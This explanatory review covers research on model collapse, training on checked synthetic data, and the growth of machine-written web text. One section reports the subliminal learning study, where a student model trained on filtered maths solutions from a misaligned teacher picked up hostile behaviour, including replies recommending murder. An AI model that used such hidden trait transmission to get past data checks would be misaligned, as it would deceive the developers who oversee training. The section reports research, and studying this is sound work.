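Suppose a model simulates 100 coin tosses, takes the share of heads as its new probability of heads, and repeats this until it can only produce heads. Now add one outside data point to each generation, a toss of a real, fair coin. Half the time the real coin lands tails, which gives 100 heads in 101 tosses and a new probability of heads of 100/101. The model can then produce tails again, so it can't stay stuck on heads permanently.

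Jangjoo and colleagues found, to their surprise, that this works however many data points the model generates. With a million tosses, one outside toss has very little influence on each generation, but the random error in each generation is also very small. Both shrink at the same rate as the number of tosses grows, so the outside toss still has an effect in the long run.

However, avoiding collapse in this sense does not make the model accurate. According to their formula, if the outside coin is fair and the model runs for a long time, its probability of heads is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so it is as likely to be between 0% and 10% as between 45% and 55%. With 50 outside tosses per generation, it would typically stay within about five percentage points of the correct 50%.

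Rare cases benefit even less. If the outside data point in each generation is one word drawn from human text, a surname with a probability of 1 in 1,000 will be added this way only once every 1,000 generations on average, and will usually disappear soon afterwards. With 1,000 words per generation, the same formula implies that the surname would be missing about 99% of the time.

The result gives no reason to think that one human sentence would protect a language model. The outside data point has to be added in every generation. The proof also assumes that each model fits its data as well as possible and that its output is a fair random sample. If a decoding rule removed rare words in every generation, one human sentence among millions could hardly make up for the loss. Jangjoo and colleagues note that large neural networks have far more parameters than the theory assumes.

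The researchers write that the effect of outside data depends on the model and on where the data comes from, whereas the announcement refers to "all cases". The announcement also says that a prior belief can prevent collapse without outside data, but a prior was not enough in the researchers' own Poisson example. According to King's College London, the team found similar behaviour in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network, and hopes to test larger networks next.

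### The claim that collapse is inevitable

Two weeks before the announcement from London, the popular technology site Hackaday reported nearly the opposite. In *Why Model Collapse In LLMs Is Inevitable With Self-Learning*, it said that language models need constant training on human data to prevent collapse. It based this on a paper by Hector Zenil, which it described as showing that models degenerate whenever the supply of outside data is reduced.

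In the revised version of *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) correct their earlier claim that the share of outside data must stay above some minimum. They now show that the share can shrink towards zero without causing collapse, as long as it shrinks slowly enough.

Their argument starts with a model whose distribution differs from the real one. Each generation's distribution is a mixture of the real distribution and the model's current one. If the real share is a half, then a third, then a quarter and so on, the difference is multiplied by 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4. After nine generations only a tenth of it is left, and it continues to fall towards zero. If the real share is instead a quarter, then a ninth, then a sixteenth and so on, the corrections shrink too quickly, and the difference never falls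 below half its original size. The difference falls to zero only if the sum of the real shares grows without limit.

That calculation ignores sampling error. When Zenil and colleagues include it, they add a second condition, that the number of outside examples per generation keeps growing. Together, the two conditions are enough for the model to approach the real distribution, though they may not be necessary. This fits well with the King's College result that one outside example per generation keeps a simple model from getting stuck. Adding a growing number can also make the model accurate.

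Zenil and colleagues find that collapse is inevitable only under much narrower conditions. Each model must train on a fixed number of samples from the previous one, with no outside data, no selection and nothing kept from earlier generations. The researchers call this result "intentionally narrow" and say it does not describe neural networks in general. If a model could instead learn from an unlimited sample of its own output, it could at best reproduce itself exactly, without collapsing or improving.

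Their main conclusion is that training a model only to imitate its predecessor provides no way to distinguish a better successor from a merely different one, so improvement requires an outside standard. That standard could come from human text, an experiment, or a proof checker. The revised paper therefore doesn't show that collapse is inevitable. Hackaday described the result more accurately when it reported that a statistical model cannot improve itself without something outside it.

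One reader made the simpler objection in the comments that a model does not change unless someone trains it, and if a training run goes badly, the developers can delete the result and return to the previous version. This is true, and it means existing chatbots will not suddenly get worse, but it would not help developers who wanted a newer model and had only poor data to train it on.

### What counts as collapse

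Much of this dispute is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some concern the distribution of a model's output, such as the loss of rare cases or the appearance of things that were never in the original data. Others concern the size of the model's error, and these cause most of the disagreement about accumulation.

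Two groups drew opposite conclusions from the same graph. Sina Alemohammad and colleagues trained a model on pictures of faces, adding synthetic pictures to a fixed set of real ones. The error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad's team called this collapse because the model had got worse, while Gerstgrasser's team said collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped growing.

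There are at least three questions a researcher could ask about error: whether it grows without limit, whether the latest model is worse than the first, and whether it is worse than a model trained on the same amount of human data. The regression example gives different answers after ten generations, with the first model's error set to 1:

| Training data | Error | Grows without limit? | Worse than the first model? | Error with the same amount of human data |
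|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 10 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Synthetic only, but growing | 2.93 | Yes, slowly | Yes | about 0.1 |
| Accumulation | 1.55 | No | Yes | about 0.1 |

Accumulation generally passes the first test and fails the other two. The exception is the TinyStories experiments, where it also passed the second because the later models had lower perplexity than the first. Strong model collapse means failing only the third test, and a model could have it while improving on every earlier model.

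The choice of definition also affects how one reads the *Nature* paper. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that part of its proof for bell curves concerns unlimited error, which is neither of the two stages in the paper's own definition of model collapse. They read the perplexity graph from its language-model experiment as rising at first and then levelling off. On that reading, the experiment, which is the most famous example of model collapse, would not meet the strictest definition, which requires unlimited error.

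The loss in that experiment is still real, and a definition that requires unlimited error is probably too lenient for most practical purposes. A chatbot that became twice as bad and then stayed that way would be useless to many people. But a definition that counts any increase in error would include differences no user could detect.

Schaeffer and colleagues give a separate forecast for each kind of harm. They expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in error, because developers add synthetic data to human data and use larger and better datasets each time. They do expect models to lose some rare cases, but cannot say how many or how fast. They also think synthetic data may change how much a model gains from additional data. The first forecast agrees well with the experiments on accumulation, at least for random sampling at a temperature of 1. The second is harder to check because most of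 those experiments measured average error, which can stay low while rare cases disappear, as in the example of the missing glasses.

The third test is usually the most useful for a developer, but its result depends on what other data is available. If the developer can collect more human text, synthetic text is a poor substitute when the model learns less from it. Otherwise, the developer would realistically have to train on less data or reuse the same text, and synthetic data can then be an improvement, as it was for Gemma when real examples were scarce.

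## Training on model output that has been checked or selected

The warning's fourth premise is that model output goes into training unselected. This was true of the *Nature* experiment, where everything one model generated became training data for the next. Developers who generate training data on purpose usually filter it first. They run generated programs to see whether they work, check mathematics answers against known solutions, or have people or other models grade the text. A model trained on what remains may avoid collapse, and may even outperform the model that generated the data.

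### What a checker adds

Suppose a model attempts 100 mathematics problems ten times each and gets 300 of its 1,000 answers right. A checker accepts 95% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. It therefore accepts 285 right answers and 35 wrong ones, so about 89% of the accepted answers are right. If the developer had picked 320 answers at random, about 30% would have been right, the same as before selection. The improvement comes entirely from the checker, which adds information about which answers are right.

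A model often cannot identify which of its own answers are right. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues trained a small neural network to find the eigenvalues of a matrix, a set of numbers calculated from a grid of other numbers. They counted an answer as right if it was within 1% of the true values. With greedy decoding, the model was right for 20.2% of the matrices. When they used beam search to list 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one candidate was right for 60.4% of the matrices, but the candidate the model rated most probable was right for only 19.2%.

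The researchers then had this model calculate eigenvalues for millions of new matrices and trained new models from scratch on its greedy answers. A model trained without a checker did worse than the old one, even with 10 million examples, 50 times as many as the old model had. Accuracy nearly doubled, compared with the old model, in one trained with a perfect checker.

### How good the checker must be

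Feng and colleagues also worked out how good a checker has to be in a simple case, where every question has a yes-or-no answer and the amount of data is unlimited. If the checker accepts right answers with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ, the new model learns the task perfectly as long as the old model's error rate is below

1/(1 + ψ/φ).

This means that more of the accepted answers must be right than wrong. For the checker in the example, the limit is 1/(1 + 0.05/0.95), or 95%, so an error rate of 70% is well within it. Without a checker, φ and ψ are equal and the limit is 50%. A successor trained on the same model's unchecked answers would learn to give the wrong answer every time, because when most answers to yes-or-no questions are wrong, giving the wrong answer looks like a consistent rule.

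Wrong answers did less harm in the eigenvalue task. When the researchers deliberately let just over half of them into the training data, the new model still matched the old one. The paper describes this as close to the theoretical limit, but for a model that is wrong 80% of the time, the formula would allow only about a quarter of the wrong answers through. The likely reason for the difference is that more than half of the wrong answers were within 2% of the true values.

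A more capable model is not always better at selecting training data. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a large collection of news articles with human-written summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. They tried several ways of selecting its summaries for further training. Selection by Llama-3, which wrote better summaries, worked about as well as random selection. Selecting the summaries that Llama-2 rated most predictable worked better, perhaps because these were easy to learn from. The researchers attribute part of this gain to the extra articles, which were written by people and new to the original model.

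The best method was to keep the summaries that shared the most words with the human-written ones. A model trained on the top eighth scored higher than one trained on all the human summaries. However, the researchers used the same word-overlap score to choose the summaries and to test the model, which favours this method. This method also needed a human summary of every article, so most of the information it used came from people.

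### What selection cannot restore

A model's average accuracy can hide large differences between problems. Suppose the model in the first example solves 40 of the 100 problems 60% of the time, another 20 problems 30% of the time, and the remaining 40 never. It still gets 300 of its 1,000 answers right, and the checker accepts these:

| Problems | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
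| 40 solved 60% of the time | 228 | 8 |
| 20 solved 30% of the time | 57 | 7 |
| 40 never solved | 0 | 20 |

The accepted answers are much more accurate than the full set, but they underrepresent the harder problems. The easiest problems make up 40% of the original problems but account for 80% of the accepted right answers. For the 40 problems the model never solves, the next model trains on 20 answers, all of them wrong.

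More attempts can help, but only if the model has some chance of finding the answer. In the eigenvalue experiment, about 40% of the matrices had no correct answer among the 50 candidates. That share rose to 77% when Feng and colleagues tightened the standard to within 0.5% of the true values.

The next model may still learn to solve some of these problems. With the perfect checker, the new model got nearly twice as many matrices right as the old one, even though every training example was a matrix the old model could already handle. It presumably learned a more reliable method from the easier cases, which is possible when problems share a method, as in arithmetic. Selection is less useful for recovering the tail, such as an obscure surname or a minor historical event, because a model cannot work out these facts from correct facts about other people or events.

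### Many rounds with an imperfect checker

If a checker has a consistent bias, repeated selection gradually passes that bias to the model. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10, a checker's estimate is 11, and a model's initial estimate is 8. If each round of checking and retraining halves the gap between the two estimates, the model's estimates after the first four rounds are 9.5, 10.25, 10.63 and 10.81. Its error falls from 2 to 0.5 and then 0.25, but then rises toward 1.

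Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, proved that in linear regression the model converges to the checker's estimate of the coefficients if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. Their checker accepts an example when it is close enough to what that estimate predicts. A stricter checker makes the model converge faster but doesn't change the result. If the checker is unbiased, the model converges to the true coefficients. Without a checker, retraining doesn't pull the model in any particular direction.

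Yi and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on 500 real images, then retrained it 40 times on its own output, each time keeping the 10% of images that a second network, the checker, rated most realistic. Without selection, the images deteriorated badly. With a checker trained on 60,000 real images, they improved quickly and then levelled off. The best result was 21.2 on a standard measure of how far generated images differ from real ones. Weaker checkers led to an earlier plateau or even to worse images.

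A generator trained directly on all 60,000 images scored 17.6, so anyone who had those images would have done better to train on them. Verification is more useful when a developer has a good checker but little data. The researchers suggest two reasons for the plateau: 500 images contain limited variety, and the checker rejected too many images of the kinds that were difficult for the generator. They had already prevented the checker from favouring some digits over others by selecting the best images of each digit separately.

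In a language test, they retrained a model with 135 million parameters on its own news summaries for 15 rounds, again choosing the summaries most similar to human ones. The scores rose at first, then stabilised. Without selection, the scores fluctuated around the starting level and did not collapse, perhaps because every summary was still based on a human-written article.

The proof assumes that one set of parameters is correct, but Yi and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no single true model of natural language. A model trained on checked essays or conversations would therefore have no obvious "truth" to converge to, and might come to reflect the checker's preferences instead.

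### Language structure over ten generations

The most detailed study of selection and language structure, Guo, Wu and Yiu's *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), compared model collapse to the way languages change as each generation of people learns from the last. In earlier experiments with people, languages passed down this way became simpler and easier to learn, but they stayed expressive only if people also had to use them to communicate. If the same is true of language models, a filter that tests whether text communicates something should preserve structure, while a random filter should not.

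The researchers trained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, each on its own output, for ten generations, with 50,000 passages per generation and no new human text. As in the *Nature* experiment, each generation started from the original pre-trained model. The researchers kept all the passages in one version, a random 70% in another, and the 70% that did best on three tasks in a third. They used a larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, to test whether a reader could answer questions from a passage, whether the passage contradicted itself, and whether a summary kept its meaning.

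To measure structure, the researchers tested whether the language was compositional, meaning that sentences with similar meanings tended to have similar forms. For example, "Anna sent a letter to Peter" and "The nurse handed a cup to the patient" describe the same kind of event with the same grammar. In LLaMA-2's unfiltered output, the compositionality score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by generation 3, then fell to 0.31 by generation 10. The score ended at 0.33 with random filtering, which was not significantly different from the unfiltered result, and at 0.48 with the task-based filter. The results for Mistral were similar.

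A smaller study also found that filtering text at random did not help, while filtering it for quality did. In Adapala's *The Anti-Ouroboros Effect* (2025), a score based on overlap with reference texts rose by 6.6% over five generations with a quality filter, but fell by 4.2% with a random filter and by 3.5% with no filter.

The task-based filter did not keep the language as it was, though. Guo and colleagues tracked how often the models used regular word forms, such as "wringed" for "wrung", and did this in German and Turkish as well as English. These are the results for LLaMA-2:

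| Measure | Original text | Generation 10, no filter | Generation 10, task-based filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match between form and meaning (English) | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Regular word forms, English | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Regular word forms, German | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Regular word forms, Turkish | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.79 |

The filter slowed the loss of irregular forms but did not prevent it. In English, these forms declined by 15% with the filter and 43% without it. The filter can miss this loss because a passage containing "wringed" can still be useful for answering questions and easy to summarise. The filtered text was also more compositional than human writing, which scored 0.43, so the filter seems to have pushed the language towards text that does well on its tests.

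The researchers measured compositionality only in English, so there is no evidence that the filter preserves it in other languages. The checker was larger than the models it selected text for, and may have passed on some of its knowledge through the text it selected. A check with a model from a different family gave similar results, which makes it less likely that the filter simply favoured text resembling LLaMA's own.

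### Changing the training method

Verification needs a way to recognise good output. Some researchers have instead tried to change how models train, so that synthetic data does less damage even when nobody knows which data is good.

In September 2026, *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) reported on one such method, published in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence*. The method's name and main result match those in *ForTIFAI*, a 2025 preprint by researchers in San Diego and at Stanford, so the journal article is probably a later version of that paper. The method, truncated cross-entropy, ignores every token that the model already gives a high probability, typically more than 0.9. For example, if the model gives "York" a probability close to 1 as the next word, it isn't trained on that word. Models tend to give especially high probabilities to text they generated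 themselves, so the method reduces the influence of synthetic text without anyone having to identify it.

The researchers tested the method on two models with about a billion parameters each. At each of six stages, the latest model rewrote all the earlier training text, and the researchers added a new batch of human text. The human share fell from all of the text to about a sixth. They counted a model as failed when it answered fewer than 75% of questions about the first batch correctly (guessing would get 50%). This happened between the first and second rewriting with ordinary training, and after the third with the new method.

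According to Parker, the method lets models tolerate a proportion of synthetic data more than 2.3 times as high. But the experiment behind that figure measured how much retraining the models withstood before failing, not the proportion of synthetic data, and the preprint's own conclusion gives the factor as 1.7. On benchmarks, after five rounds on Wikipedia text, the LLaMA model trained with the new method scored 1.7 percentage points higher on average than the one trained normally, but it had been 1.9 points ahead when both trained only on human text. On these tests, the method seems to have made training slightly better in general, with no sign that it slowed the decline.

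Sumit and colleagues tested truncated cross-entropy in their study of confidence. It largely prevented the growth in overconfidence, but it hardly improved how often the model gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one. Focal loss, a related method that reduces the weight of confident predictions without ignoring them, raised that rate from about 71% to 74% but left the model underconfident by 13 percentage points. Rescaling the model's confidence afterwards corrected most of the underconfidence.

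A model could also check its own output. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, proposed this for cases where human data is scarce. According to Sumit and colleagues, the proof covers models that keep only the output they are most confident about. When Sumit and colleagues kept the more confident half of their model's answers, the model became more overconfident, although they ran this test only once. The two results are compatible, since a model can avoid collapse and still become overconfident. A model that is confident in wrong answers will select them, so self-checking is a poor substitute for outside information.

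"Dreaming Learning", the method Benati and colleagues tested, counteracts the narrowing effect of low temperatures. During training, the model also generates text at a temperature above 1 and learns from it. Suppose a word has a 10% chance of coming next and one other word has the remaining 90%. At a temperature of 0.8, the rarer word's chance falls to about 6%, while at 1.1 it rises to about 12%. Training on text generated at both low and high temperatures partly cancels the bias.

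In the system with ten states, the method kept the transitions from becoming more predictable over 5,000 generations, though they settled into a slightly different pattern from the original. In the LSTM trained on novels, it stopped the decline at both temperatures tested. It was much less successful with GPT-2. After 15 generations, perplexity on Wikipedia articles was about 980 with the method, half the 1,960 without it, but both models were by then very bad at predicting human text. The method also roughly doubles the computation needed to generate text at each step and requires careful tuning.

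Neither truncated cross-entropy nor Dreaming Learning gives a model new information about which statements are true or which rare words people use, so these methods can slow the loss of that information but cannot restore it.

### How developers use synthetic data

Developers' technical reports from 2025 describe at least three uses of synthetic data, and all differ from the *Nature* experiment in important ways.

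One is to rewrite human text. The Chinese company Moonshot AI described this in *Kimi K2* (2025), its report on a large language model. Good human text is limited, and repeating it too often gives diminishing returns, so the company had a model rephrase documents in different styles and checked that each version kept the original meaning. In one test, an early version of Kimi K2 answered about 24% of a set of factual questions correctly after training on the original text ten times, and about 29% after training once on each of ten rewritings. The facts here come from human documents and the model supplies only the wording, whereas in the *Nature* experiment the model had to invent what came next. Rewriting could still replace unusual phrasing with ordinary phrasing.

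Another use is distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the output of a larger "teacher" model. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training the smaller Qwen3 models this way. In the *Nature* experiment, each model learned from the output of another of the same size and ability, so it could only pick up what its predecessor had learned, with some errors added. In distillation, the teacher has learned more than the student, so the student can improve a great deal before it reaches the teacher's level. It may still miss some of the rarer things the teacher has learned.

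Qwen3 also comes closer to the *Nature* experiment in one respect, because its pre-training data included output from the previous generation of models. Alibaba used Qwen2.5 models to write textbooks, questions and answers, and computer code, which supplied trillions of the 36 trillion tokens. The rest was a huge amount of other data, so this was much more like accumulation than replacement.

The use that differs most is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this raised one model's accuracy on a difficult American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek then had a model trained this way generate worked solutions, discarded those with wrong answers, and fine-tuned another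 model on the roughly 600,000 that remained. Both steps improved a model by training it on model output, which would be hard to explain if synthetic data were harmful in itself.

These methods make the fourth premise false for much of the synthetic data that developers create on purpose. The evidence is strongest for mathematics and programming, where developers can check output reliably and with little effort. No comparable test exists for whether an essay is original or a historical account is balanced, so developers must rely on human or model judges, whose biases can accumulate. The premise may still hold for machine-written text that developers collect from the web by accident, since nobody has checked most of it.

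### What a quality filter can miss

Even text that passes every check can change a model in unexpected ways. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, July 2025) reported that one language model can pick up another's traits from data that seems unrelated to those traits. *Nature* published a fuller version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in April 2026.

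In the main experiment, the researchers told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained more than numbers and punctuation, then fine-tuned a "student" on the rest. The student started as the same model as the teacher, without the instruction about owls. It named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Training on numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

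More worrying traits can spread in the same way. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which is known to make models behave badly in unrelated conversations. This teacher then solved school mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only solutions with the right answer and no sign of bad behaviour. An answer checker of the kind used in reinforcement learning would have passed all of these solutions. A student trained on them gave harmful or hostile replies, some recommending murder, to about 8% of neutral questions, compared with below 1% for students of well-behaved teachers.

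Students learned a teacher's preference only when both came from the same base model or from base models that behave almost identically. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could influence each other, probably because they share a starting point, but GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5-7B mostly could not. The student also had to train on the data, as showing it the same numbers in a prompt had no effect.

Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, and giving the teacher a trait moves its parameters slightly in some direction. If a student starts from the same parameters and learns to imitate the teacher on any task, its first small step will almost always be at least partly in that direction. There is no reason to expect this of a student that starts from different parameters. The proof covers only one very small step, so it does not predict how strong the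 effect will be after normal training. Nature Asia's summary of the study adds that the mechanism is still unclear and that most of the traits tested, such as favourite animals, were simple.

Later work suggests the effect is fragile, at least in models that outsiders can study. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) looked at LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to a model's parameters and leaves the originals unchanged. In Qwen2.5-7B and a Gemma model, the effect was strongest when this addition was medium-sized. It disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the parameters.

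The effect also depended on the instructions that came before a conversation. Qwen2.5-7B normally mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, this rose to as much as 50% when the standard opening instruction was present in both training and testing. The share never exceeded about 13% with no instruction in testing, or about 20% with one that named ChatGPT instead of Qwen. Nief and colleagues traced most of the effect to how the model processed the word "Qwen" in the instruction.

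The title of their paper may be too strong. Cloud and colleagues got their strongest results with OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The theorem also applies to neural networks in general, with or without LoRA. The evidence so far is that the effect is real but easily disrupted in open models. Nobody outside OpenAI can say why it is more reliable in OpenAI's models.

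Subliminal learning can arise from the same practice as model collapse, training models on their predecessors' output, but it is a different problem because the student gains a trait and need not lose any rare cases. A developer who repeatedly fine-tunes the same base model on output from its own earlier versions meets the main condition for subliminal learning, however carefully the output has been checked. Pre-training each new model from fresh random parameters should mostly avoid it.

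## Machine-written text on the web and in training data

The warning's fifth premise is that the web is filling with machine-written text and that this text ends up in developers' training data. The first claim is well supported, although estimates of the share for 2026 range from a tenth to a half, depending on what researchers count. The second is probably true, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much machine-written web text the leading models train on.

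### How much of the web is machine-written

Most estimates use Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that has saved copies of public web pages since 2008. Developers rely on it heavily for pre-training.

In the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 web crawls. They ran the text through Open Pangram, which detects patterns typical of AI writing. In the July 2026 crawl, 10% of pages showed significant signs that AI had written or edited them. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was over a third.

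The two figures differ because a crawl contains many pages that people wrote years ago. The higher figure is less certain, since only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date in their code. Pew Research Center warns that the dated pages are not a random subset of the web.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages and corrected for the detectors' errors. They estimate that AI had written or edited text on 24% of pages in August 2026. For English-language pages, their estimate was 33%, more than three times Pew's, although both teams used Common Crawl and Open Pangram.

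Several differences in method raise the second estimate. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, added an allowance for machine-written pages that the detectors missed, and seem to have used a setting that flags pages more readily. It is unclear whether these differences explain the whole gap.

The highest estimate comes from the marketing agency Graphite. Its *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), by José Luis Paredes and colleagues, averages the results of three commercial detectors on 55,400 English-language articles. It estimates that about half of new articles have been mainly AI-generated since early 2025. An earlier Graphite study, reported in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), found a similar share using a single detector. Axios also cited a 2022 Europol report that predicted 90% of online content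 would be AI-generated by 2026, far above any of these estimates.

In *DeGenTWeb*, the computer scientists He and Govindan (2026) counted websites instead of pages, looking for English-language sites where AI had written most of the informational text.

| Source | What the researchers counted | Machine-written share |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, but only pages dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
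| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages only in English, August 2026 | 33% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% |
| He and Govindan | English sites archived January to July 2026 | 21% |

Graphite found that the machine-written share of new articles had stopped rising, but Visokay and colleagues found that the share across the whole web was rising faster, by 8.1 percentage points a year since 2025 compared with 4.6 before. If half of new articles continued to be machine-written, the overall share would keep rising as new pages accumulated, but this would not by itself make it rise faster. The acceleration probably comes partly from pages that Graphite did not count. For example, on pages that mix English with another language, growth rose from 2.7 to 9.2 points a year.

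Machine-written text is also unevenly spread. Visokay and colleagues found it on 29.5% of .com pages but only about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. Nearly four-fifths of the increase since 2021 came from the 99% of domains with the fewest important links, such as those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a Louisville dog-walking service. A developer who favours well-known sites would therefore collect less machine-written text.

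### How detection errors distort the share

Visokay and colleagues measured how often the detector Open Pangram flags human-written pages as machine-written by running it on pages crawled before 2022, when the web contained almost no AI text. It flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual pages. On one set of English test texts, it identified about 72% of the AI-written ones.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 pages are machine-written, and a detector catches 720 of them. If it also wrongly flags 4.5% of the 9,000 human-written pages, or 405, it flags 1,125 pages in total, which is 11% of all pages. This is close to the true 10% only because the misses and false positives nearly cancel out. More than a third of the flagged pages are human-written. At a false-positive rate of 28.5%, the detector would flag 2,565 human-written pages, and the apparent share of machine-written pages would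 be 33%.

Researchers who know both error rates can recover the true share:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate).

In the second case, the estimate is (0.3285 − 0.285) / (0.72 − 0.285), or 10%. But mistakenly using a false-positive rate of 27% instead of 28.5% would raise it to 13%. When false positives are common, a small mistake about their frequency has a large effect on the estimate.

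He and Govindan reduced this problem by judging each site on 15 pages. Their method wrongly flagged only 0.12% of human-written sites. One of these hosted the Bible, which is very predictable to language models because it often appears in their training data.

However, their method misses much of the newest AI text. It caught none of the test sites they made with GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5, and none of the 67 sites they built in September 2026 with a commercial AI website builder. Their estimate may have fallen from 25% for sites from the first half of 2025 to 21% for early 2026 because the method missed text from newer models. A commercial detector recognised all 67 sites, but running it on 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for the free detector.

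### From the web to the training set

Developers discard most of the text they collect. In 2024, the AI company Hugging Face removed 92% of its 15-trillion-token FineWeb dataset to make FineWeb-Edu, a more educational version. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) report in *Nemotron-CC* that such filters typically remove about 90% of the data. The share of machine-written text that remains depends on what the filter selects for.

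Suppose a crawl has 10,000 pages, of which 2,400 (24%) are machine-written. A filter that keeps 4% of the machine-written pages and 9% of the human-written ones leaves 96 and 684, so the machine-written share falls to 12%. A filter that keeps 16% of the machine-written pages and 6% of the human-written ones leaves 384 and 456, so the share rises to 46%. Both filters discard about 92% of the pages.

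Some filters may favour machine-written text. A quality filter is often a small program trained to recognise good examples, and in *GneissWeb* (2025), 190,000 of the 200,000 good examples were textbooks, stories and other documents written by a language model. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a French-English model, notes that another widely used filter was also trained partly on synthetic text. Filters can also respond to style. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) found that reformatting documents to look like Wikipedia would change the decision of FineWeb-Edu's filter from reject to accept for about 7% of them. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), which tested text meant to disrupt AI training, reports that quality filters scored some generated text higher than genuine text.

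Simpler rules do not test for authorship either. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model trained mostly on Common Crawl, describes rules that remove pages with banned words in their addresses, too much repetition, or too few letters and numbers. The pages that He and Govindan counted had all passed similar rules, so plenty of machine-written text can evidently get through.

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) gives some idea of how the share of synthetic text in training data affects degradation. Le repeated the *Nature* experiment with the same small model, OPT-125m, but used random sampling instead of beam search and gave the model no human text to continue. After ten generations of training on only synthetic text, perplexity on human text had risen from 47 to 102, so beam search cannot be the only cause of rapid degradation. When half of each generation's training text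 was fresh human writing, perplexity levelled off at 52, and the training text kept 89% of its rarer words, compared with 59% without human text.

Filtering synthetic text for predictability made the loss of rare words much worse. When Le kept only the half to which the model assigned the highest probability, rare-word coverage fell to 5%, compared with 57% for a random half. Such a filter can therefore speed up early collapse while appearing to improve quality.

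### Finding text that people wrote

The safest source of human text is an archive from before 2022. The *Nature* paper suggests that developers who already have such data enjoy a "first mover advantage". Anyone can download Common Crawl's old archives, which limits this advantage. It is larger for early developers who also saved pages that have since disappeared, or who have data that never appeared on the open web.

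Old archives also go out of date. This problem is separate from model collapse, because a model can accurately copy a fact that is no longer true. Le tested this with 2,000 fictional people, some of whom moved to another city between model generations. In the most extreme test, 40% moved each time and 30% of the training text was current. Models that started from their predecessor's parameters named a former city for 21% of the people, compared with 8% for models that restarted from the original OPT-125m and at most 3% for models trained only on current text.

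Developers can accumulate data by keeping an old archive and adding new pages without labelling each one as human or synthetic. *SynthSentry* (2026) therefore overstates the case when it argues that accumulation only works if developers can tell the two apart. But developers who want a fixed share of recent human writing do need labels to identify it.

Detectors can roughly distinguish human from machine-written text, and the best detectors may soon be language models. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that the most advanced models can identify a human or AI author from a single text. However, running them on billions of pages would be very expensive, and many texts have both human and AI authors. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found that language models significantly changed the meaning of people's essays even when told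 to correct only the grammar. A developer could reasonably classify the edited essays as either human or synthetic.

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer builds into a model's choice of words so that a program can recognise the text later. Watermarks cannot identify text from models that lack them, and heavy rewriting may erase them. Making them robust is still a research problem, and *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) introduces a task on it as part of a text analysis competition.

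Developers can also license text from publishers, but they still may not know who or what wrote it. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran a detector on 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025 and flagged about 9% as partly or wholly AI-generated. In a sample of 200 flagged articles, more than nine in ten did not disclose the use of AI. Edited reference works are also affected. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) estimated that 4.4% of English Wikipedia articles created in August 2024 contained significant AI-generated text. A licence would be more useful if it required publishers to record how each text was written.

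### Who pays for new human knowledge

People may stop finding things out and writing about them if they can ask a chatbot instead. Most theories of model collapse leave this out, because they assume developers can always get more human data. Le models it with Rogers' paradox, an idea from research on how cultures change, in which copying spreads because it takes less effort than learning, until nobody gains from it.

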